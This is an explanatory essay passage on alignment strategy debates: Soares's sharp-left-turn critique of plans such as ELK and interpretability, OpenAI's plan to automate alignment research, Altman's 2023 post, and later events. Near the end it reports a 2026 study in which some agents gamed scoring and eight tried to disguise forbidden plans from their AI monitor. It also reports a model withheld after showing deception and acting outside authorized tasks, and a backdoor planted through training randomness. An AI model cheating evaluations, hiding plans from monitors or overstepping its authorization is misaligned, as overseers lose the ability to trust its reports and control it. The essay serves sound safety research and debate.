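His other objection is that the AGI's concepts may suddenly become unreadable. He imagines a scientist who scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and plans to correct their motives once they can represent genetic fitness. The scientist decodes most of the visual cortex and can tell what an animal is picturing, and the tools keep working up to the primates. Then one primate invents an internal language and many abstract ideas, and the tools for decoding images are of little use for its thoughts about topology. Soares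 expects the ELK head to fail in the same way, at the moment the AGI's capabilities take off.

If the head did keep up, it would be decoding an alien mind, which probably takes capabilities that first appear in systems that have been through the sharp left turn. Developers would then have to keep the head honest through its own turn, which is the same problem as with truthful AI.

Ben West, commenting under Soares's essay, pointed out that neuroscientists who want to understand human brains spend much of their time studying animal brains. Bensinger thought this was mostly for ethical reasons. He also gave a milder reading of the analogy, in which understanding deeply how present systems reason would be valuable, but current research wasn't close to it. Once the AI equivalent of humans arrived, there would be little time to study it before someone destroyed the world by accident. On this reading,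 the analogy is about the shortage of time and doesn't show that the tools must fail.

Christiano replied at length that he had considered four ways in which an AI might gain abilities that gradient descent didn't directly give it. It might search internally for ideas that work. Patterns of thought might compete inside it, with the more influential ones spreading. It might reason about how to think better, or it might set up new algorithms that carry risks of their own. He thought some of these were real problems but none was fatal. For example, he argued that an AI that is already aligned when it begins to improve its own thinking will try to stay aligned.

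That last answer depends on the AI being aligned beforehand, and Soares expects it to have flaws that neither people nor the AI itself have noticed. Christiano's position also requires gradient descent to learn an aligned internal search about as easily as an unaligned one. He saw no reason in principle why this should be hard, but said it was difficult to discuss without a more definite scheme. Soares's first objection therefore still stands, though he hasn't shown it to be decisive.

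Christiano has a better answer to the brain-imaging analogy. The scientist's scanner stays the same while the brains change, whereas ARC wants to update its reporter along with the AI. If the reporter is accurate before a small step of gradient descent, the task is to find one that is accurate after it. Christiano asked what the AGI would be computing when this failed, and Soares's essay gives no example. The analogy is still a worry if the gains come from outside gradient descent, because the reporter would have to keep up with some other process, but this repeats the first objection.

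Another ELK researcher thought Soares had misdescribed the goal. ARC explicitly doesn't rely on asking an AI whether it is being deceptive, since the AI might not know. It wants answers to a narrow set of questions that are enough to judge an action's consequences. This researcher saw ELK as part of a solution to outer alignment, which means giving an AI the right training objective. The sharp left turn falls roughly under inner alignment, which means making sure the AI adopts that objective.

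### The dispute over vague problems and vague solutions

Christiano's larger complaint was that Soares's "capabilities well" was too vague to work on. He thinks researchers make progress by finding the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely and trying to solve them. ARC writes down particular ways in which an AI's abilities might extend beyond its training, such as long chains of logical deduction or learning by trial and error in a new environment, and asks whether a proposed alignment method would still work in those cases. Christiano wanted to know what the well looks like and why particular methods fail in it.

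John Wentworth, an independent researcher whose own plan also appears in the survey, thought this assumed what it needed to prove. Stating a problem concretely may be the hardest part of solving it, and if so, a method that only works on concrete problems will fail. Researchers who look at many failed plans also start to see the same obstacle recur, and Wentworth thinks they should act on that pattern even before they can formalize it.

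Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant examples, not formal definitions, and that the idea of a sharp left turn didn't come from a pattern of failures. He said existing alignment methods fail for more basic reasons, and he knew of none that overcame those problems and then failed because of a sharp left turn. He compared his approach to cryptography, where an engineer who blocks a known way of intercepting messages is making progress, even if a sceptic insists that the real difficulty is that security is hard.

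One commenter suggested that Christiano finds Soares vague about problems, while Soares finds Christiano vague about solutions. Christiano disagreed. He considered Soares and Yudkowsky vague about both, and expected them to say that he was concrete only about the parts that don't matter. If Soares is right, a concrete example would be hard to find before the sharp left turn. But without one, other researchers can't tell whether they have solved the problem, so Soares needed to give at least one worked example, and he didn't.

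### Plans that go round the problem

Eric Drexler proposes dividing AI into separate services, each of which helps with part of a task and has no goals of its own for the future. Soares expects that either the services will lack real intelligence, and so be useless for ending the danger, or one of them will be general enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. He also thinks someone else would build an undivided AGI before the services could prevent it. One commenter complained that MIRI had been misrepresenting Drexler for years, and another said that AI can be fairly useful without coming anywhere near a sharp left turn.

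Andrew Critch represents political solutions in the survey. The AGI teams could agree not to race or cut corners on safety, or a major state could regulate AI worldwide. Soares says an agreement among the teams became impossible around late 2015, and he invites anyone who believes in worldwide regulation to practise on pandemic preparedness. He adds that even a successful alliance would need leaders who could tell a good technical plan from a bad one, and would have to use its time to end the danger before outsiders built an AGI. He supports such efforts anyway. A later commenter thought events since the essay had moved in Critch's favour, though not far enough to make success likely.

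### Plans that aim at the problem

Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis is that useful concepts have a common format, which depends more on the world than on the mind that uses them. If so, people who understood the format could find the concepts in an alien AI and perhaps choose one for it to pursue. Bensinger, reading a draft, asked why this counted as an attempt to solve the problem when Drexler's plan didn't. Soares answered that Drexler hopes to avoid ever using an AI that has been through the turn, while Wentworth wants a way to identify such an AI's concepts even as those concepts change. Soares doubts the hypothesis but thinks Wentworth's success would solve a large part of the problem.

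In the dialogue, the imaginary Wentworth admits that he now spends most of his time on a description of human values. The real Wentworth said this had come up once in a conversation with Yudkowsky. He was mostly studying how abstractions end up represented in minds and machines, and wanted claims he could test on existing systems and prove for new ones.

Soares also credits Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, who work on the mathematical theory of agents with support from MIRI. He thinks their research could reduce some basic confusions about how minds work. But he expects that, at the previous decade's rate, it would take a century to understand minds well enough to align one, and only three to six people were doing this sort of research. MIRI funds or offers to fund most of the researchers whose work he thinks would help, and he says openly that this is no coincidence. His test and his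 employer's grants therefore reflect the same judgement. Michael Cohen complained under Soares's essay that it left out his own design for an agent. He can prove that with one parameter set high enough, the agent won't try to kill everyone and will still eventually match human intelligence. He concedes that the design is impractical as it stands.

Soares fully endorses interpretability, the attempt to read what a neural network represents and computes, and wants more of it. He thinks it would solve the hard problem only under three conditions, and is sceptical of all of them:

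- The tools keep working on fairly difficult concepts in an AGI that has been through the turn.
- The AGI's design happens to make it especially easy to aim at a concept of the developers' choosing.
- The tools give such a deep understanding of this alien mind that people can use it to do the aiming.

He thought the field was aiming for much less. When asked what a more ambitious programme would need, Wentworth said that the tools should keep working when people change how they build AIs, and that researchers should be able to show that no dangerous reasoning takes place outside the structures they can read. He added that understanding a hundred parts separately isn't the same as understanding the whole, because if it were, researchers would already understand neural networks, whose individual neurons are simple.

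Soares rates Stuart Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation lower, as a possible small gain in safety. He couldn't follow Armstrong's published writing, so this part of the essay uses real quotations from Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman. Armstrong wants an AI's goals to be updated whenever its model of the world changes. His company's test used photographs of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the word always matches the expression, so the labels could refer to either. The program then receives unlabelled pictures where the two differ, and should detect that it might have been meant to learn either one.

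Soares took this to mean that an AI should ask for labels when its data are ambiguous, which he thought worth doing but unrelated to aiming an AGI. Armstrong answered that asking was a minor part of the method and that he had repeatedly tried to play it down. The main task was to generate possible extensions of a goal, including some that humans could survive, before choosing among them. He called the results so far a bit simplistic. His correction makes the method more relevant to Soares's problem, since Soares wants a goal that develops along with the AI's understanding, but sorting photographs is very far from a test of that.

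### The plans since 2022

Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, returned to the subject in late 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He reports that models can become misaligned by learning to cheat on their training tasks, and that researchers have begun to find remedies. One is to tell a model during training that the cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to misbehave more generally. But he doesn't think the field has yet encountered the problems that could make inner alignment hard. Early in 2024 he had listed three such problems. One was that models might become misaligned just from being scaled up, before any further training, and he gave this a 5–10% chance of being a catastrophic problem.

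This partly supports Soares's verdict on Hubinger's 2022 suggestion, because training that makes a model more capable can also damage its values, even without a sharp left turn. But the remedy is to change the training regime, which is where Hubinger had proposed looking.

Soares has become more guarded in his qualified support for interpretability. In 2022 he already feared that people would use it to make AIs more powerful long before it helped with alignment. In his later essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he extends this worry to most useful alignment research, because people have to understand an AI better to aim it, and that understanding also shows them how to make it more capable. He guesses that the big gains in capability will come first.

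The survey is most clearly dated by the absence of anything like the plan to hand alignment research over to AI agents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, describes that plan as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. Soares's verdicts on the plans he did include are mostly still untested, since they concern what would happen in a sharp left turn. The researchers' corrections have held up better than his summaries of their work, particularly on truthful AI and ELK.

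## The comments on OpenAI's plan, and what OpenAI did afterwards

Later in 2022, OpenAI published a version of the plan to hand alignment research over to AIs, in a post called "Our approach to alignment research". The company planned to improve training on human feedback, then have AIs help people judge the work of other AIs, and eventually have AIs do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares thought this was a bad plan, which they summed up as using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI", but in December they praised OpenAI for publishing it.

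### The challenge of December 2022

Rob Bensinger wrote up their statement. They thought a plan matters because it makes a company state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot inconsistencies and see what has to change if an assumption turns out to be false. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too, with branches for anything still uncertain and sensitive details left vague. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan.

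Some readers thought MIRI should have shown the two companies a draft. One argued that MIRI's criticism carries weight even when it is flawed, which makes it harder for less prominent people to disagree. Bensinger replied that far fewer people would criticize AI companies if they had to clear their posts with the companies first, and he offered to publicize any correction. When another reader asked for MIRI's own plan for solving alignment, a MIRI employee answered that MIRI didn't currently have one, but that a plan was crucial for organizations trying to build AGI.

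Within months, Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), and a member of DeepMind's alignment team shared slides from a talk on the team's strategy. The team member warned that DeepMind had not officially endorsed the slides and that they were not a complete plan. The team planned to train and oversee AIs much as OpenAI did, but it was less confident that this would work by default, so it relied more on interpretability and on tests for dangerous capabilities. It also gave AI research assistants a smaller role. The slides were useful, but they weren't the official company plan requested in the challenge.

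Yudkowsky and Soares also asked readers to criticize OpenAI's plan first, hoping this would make their own critique unnecessary. One reader spent about a week writing *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*. Another spent two hours on a list of thirteen points, and complained that OpenAI had not said how it would notice if its assumptions were wrong. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment work, thanked the critics and asked for more criticism.

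### Altman's post and Soares's comments

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out the company's wider strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February 2023. Altman (2023) said that OpenAI would release successively stronger systems, a policy known as continuous deployment, so that society could adapt gradually and the company could learn from the systems' use. Many at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, because an early arrival would leave less spare computing power for it to exploit all at once and slow improvement would give researchers time to learn from experience.

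Altman promised that OpenAI would become increasingly cautious and endorsed outside audits before new releases. He also pointed to protections in OpenAI's structure. Its charter committed it to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI, and the company capped what its shareholders could earn.

Soares was one of ten outside reviewers whom Altman thanked by name. In his published comments, he goes through the post passage by passage, giving Altman's draft, his own comment on it and the final text, with Altman's cuts in red and additions in blue. Where he thought Altman had missed his point, he added a blunter follow-up. He left out some of the draft at Altman's request.

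On continuous deployment, the draft said OpenAI had to keep releasing weaker systems to "avoid" having only one shot to get AGI right. Soares replied that this wouldn't help with the one-shot problems he expected, because he thinks the sharp change will come however gradually companies release their products. He also suspected the policy was a rationalization for continuing the enjoyable work of making AIs more capable. Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize". In his follow-up, Soares wrote that none of the leading companies seemed on track to have what they would need in a one-shot situation.

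Altman also wanted everyone to share in the benefits of AGI, access to it, and its governance. Soares agreed about the benefits, but giving everyone access sounded to him like "a nuclear bomb in every household", because he expects early AGIs to be able to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. He thinks equal access becomes critical once the acute risk period is over. Altman left the sentence unchanged and has kept to the idea. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) describes an essay in which he floated giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", a share of computing power. The two men disagree mostly about what an early AGI could do. Altman's proposal is reckless if such a system could defeat every army, but Soares's comparison is badly off if it is more like a very good employee.

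Of Soares's comments, the one on the balance between safety and capabilities came closest to changing the substance of the post. The draft called it a false dichotomy to discuss the two separately, since OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Soares granted that they were connected, but said capabilities were so far ahead that alignment would need many years to catch up even if capabilities work paused. He wrote that at the current ratio of safety progress to capability progress, or even a slightly better one, "we die". Altman added a sentence saying that this ratio must increase. He didn't say by how much or how to measure it, so OpenAI could satisfy the sentence and still fall well short of what Soares thought necessary.

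The last of these exchanges was about a passage, now withheld, that referred to the 2022 alignment plan. Soares commented that the approach "basically doesn't work unless the early systems are already very aligned". Altman deleted the sentence, but OpenAI hadn't given up the idea. The final post still includes a plan to use AI to help people evaluate complex models and, later, to come up with better alignment techniques.

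Soares praised a good deal of the post. He wrote "hooray" beside Altman's statement that OpenAI would act as if the risks were existential, and called the profit cap "rad" and the clause about assisting a rival "really cool". In a follow-up, he warned that his praise didn't mean he thought the company had absorbed these points. He thought it likely that OpenAI would fail to live up to them and was "on track to get everyone killed".

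His overall impression was that Altman had reworded the post to allow for more views, sometimes including Soares's, without changing his own mind on anything important. The edits fit that impression. For example, after Soares objected to making AGI "an amplifier of human will", Altman changed the phrase to the vaguer "an amplifier of humanity". But the post was a public statement that many people had reviewed, so it is weak evidence of what Altman privately believed.

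### Replies to the comments

Soares had hoped for a back-and-forth with Altman, and guessed that he hadn't got one because he had been too mild. A reader suggested that Altman might not have realized Soares wanted a discussion, since few of the comments asked a question, and that proposed edits would have been easier to act on. This seems right, because when Soares did ask Altman to clarify a vague promise to change OpenAI's plans if the dangers grew, Altman added that he meant the plans for continuous deployment. Altman doesn't appear to have answered the published comments.

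Another reader disagreed with much of Altman's post but defended its reliance on iteration. The reader argued that if AGI is deadly because people can't learn from their mistakes in the usual way, it isn't crazy to look for a way to make such learning possible before trying to work everything out from first principles. But OpenMind, the lab Soares invented, also learned from experience and drew the wrong conclusion. So this defence works only if weaker systems fail in ways that show how stronger ones will fail.

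Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, thought OpenAI wasn't being gradual at all. He argued that a company that wanted society to adapt would release one AI, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander compared OpenAI's post to a statement from ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

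Alexander tried to construct better arguments for speed than OpenAI's post contained. One was that responsible companies might race now to keep a lead of, say, two years, then use it to slow down once researchers have dangerous AIs to study. Another was that fast research now might use up the easy improvements, so that later AIs could advance only by acquiring so much computing power that people would notice. He was sceptical of both, because competitors had matched OpenAI's language models within months and because the arguments require companies and governments to behave well later. He still welcomed OpenAI's commitments, and asked the company to say exactly what would trigger them.

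### Should AIs do the alignment research?

In October 2023, Soares gave his reasons for rejecting this part of the plan in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He expects AIs to be useful for capabilities research long before they are useful for alignment. He also doubts that AIs able to solve alignment would want to.

The second obstacle he describes is that people can't tell real solutions from fake ones. He imagines regulators hearing from three companies. One boasts that its AI rarely says bad words, another reports that its AI can't deceive people yet, and a third promises to organize its AIs into a bureaucracy that will solve alignment. He thinks the regulators can't choose well without a mature science of how these minds work. He considers the correct answer to be that nobody understands the systems well enough to proceed, and he thinks it unlikely that any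 of the proposals will say so.

The third obstacle is that a theory of alignment must work the first time an AI really could take over. Soares gives the example of a country that tests a future dictator, Bob, by making him mock dictator of a town, where Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up. He adds that Newton's mechanics passed a huge number of tests but would still send a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light off course. He recommends stopping the development of smarter AIs altogether and looking for another route, such as uploading (running human minds on computers).

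One commenter disputed the essay's premise that understanding an AI well enough to align it also shows people how to make it much more capable. The commenter argued that getting a network to generalize safely may require knowing its broad properties, whereas rewriting it as an efficient machine requires understanding how it works in detail. Another commenter noted that research on uploading would reveal how the brain works, which could also speed up AI.

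Leike (2022) had answered several such objections in advance in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He said that OpenAI only had to align a system good enough to make more progress on alignment than people can, rather than solve alignment once and for all. Such a system could be fairly narrow, with no internet access, no long-term goals and no lasting memory. Researchers would throw away anything it produced that they couldn't rigorously evaluate.

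This also answers an argument that one reader had made in reply to the December challenge. An intelligent AI that knows its developers are selecting it for good behaviour will behave well whatever it wants, so

P(behaves well | aligned) ≈ P(behaves well | misaligned)

and its good behaviour tells them almost nothing. Leike proposes to judge the AI's research, which people can check even if they can't read its motives. So his plan depends on his claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it.

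Leike's best evidence for that claim comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This agreement shows that reviewers aren't guessing, but two committees can agree and both be wrong, and the researchers who submitted the papers were presumably not trying to hide a fatal flaw. Leike concedes that deliberate deception may be much harder to catch. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in the model's training, and an evaluator who had never heard of this trick would miss it.

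He replied to the worry that AIs will also speed up capabilities research by saying that others will automate that research anyway, and that a company could then shift computing power to alignment when it needed to. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* objects that this works only if alignment takes very few resources or OpenAI has a large lead and the discipline to hold back. Soares's point about the order of events is hard to answer without one of these conditions.

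OpenAI nonetheless went ahead with the approach. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, and gave it four years to solve the problem. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Mowshowitz (2023) called this a real and meaningful commitment, but didn't see how the plan made the hard parts easier. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, Leike again gave the ease of evaluation as a main reason for his optimism.

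By 2026 he had moved to Anthropic, where he reported that Claude wrote almost all of his team's research code. In *Alignment is not solved* he also admitted that the team spent much of 2025 on tasks with no clear measure of success and made little progress. Alignment research is such a task, and he hoped to make parts of it measurable. A commenter replied that human science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, but copies of one model may all make the same ones.

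### The 2026 study of automated researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well AIs do at the measurable part in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For Anthropic's fellowship programme, they had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known failures in small open models, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken opinion.

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any score. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, using the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

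(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops to zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark.

Chen and colleagues report that the best methods achieved 96% of the possible improvement for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured), 82% for deception, 41% for power-seeking and 26% for sycophancy. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods probably made the models worse in some ways, since scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on capabilities was too coarse to reject drops of that size.

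The agents also did better than people. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods. On all seven failures they addressed, the best AI method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, since the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the winning AI method was the best of about 150. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so much of the agents' advantage is that they can try so many methods.

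In a test closer to Leike's plan, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%.

These results make it hard to argue that AIs will be useless for alignment until it is too late, at least where a benchmark can measure whether a fix works. They don't refute Soares's claim about order, because the study didn't compare progress on alignment with progress on capabilities. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly, since feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

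They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from its reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts. But Claude Opus 4.8 also approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so the study has the weakness that Leike's commenter described, which is that the researcher and the reviewer share any blind spot the model has.

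### OpenAI's record since the post

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that removed the cap on its investors' profits and gave them ordinary shares, although its nonprofit kept formal control. OpenAI doesn't seem to have offered to assist any rival under its charter, or to have published the precise triggers that Alexander wanted. In its revised safety framework of April 2025, it says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to race.

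ARC did test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and government institutes in Britain and the United States later tested some models in advance. OpenAI chose to allow these tests, and the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers who had once had months were now getting days. OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, following the resignations of Sutskever and Leike. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Fortune reported that the team had never received the computing power it was promised.

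OpenAI's record on caution is mixed. In March 2025 the company said that it had once expected AGI to arrive at a single decisive moment, but now saw it as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. It cited its slow release of GPT-2 in 2019 as an example of the disproportionate caution that came from the old view. This moved the company further from Soares, who still expects a decisive moment.

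More recently, though, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Withholding a model because of its alignment is the kind of caution Altman promised in 2023. But it relies on tests that reveal the problem before release, and Soares expects those tests to stop working after a sharp left turn.
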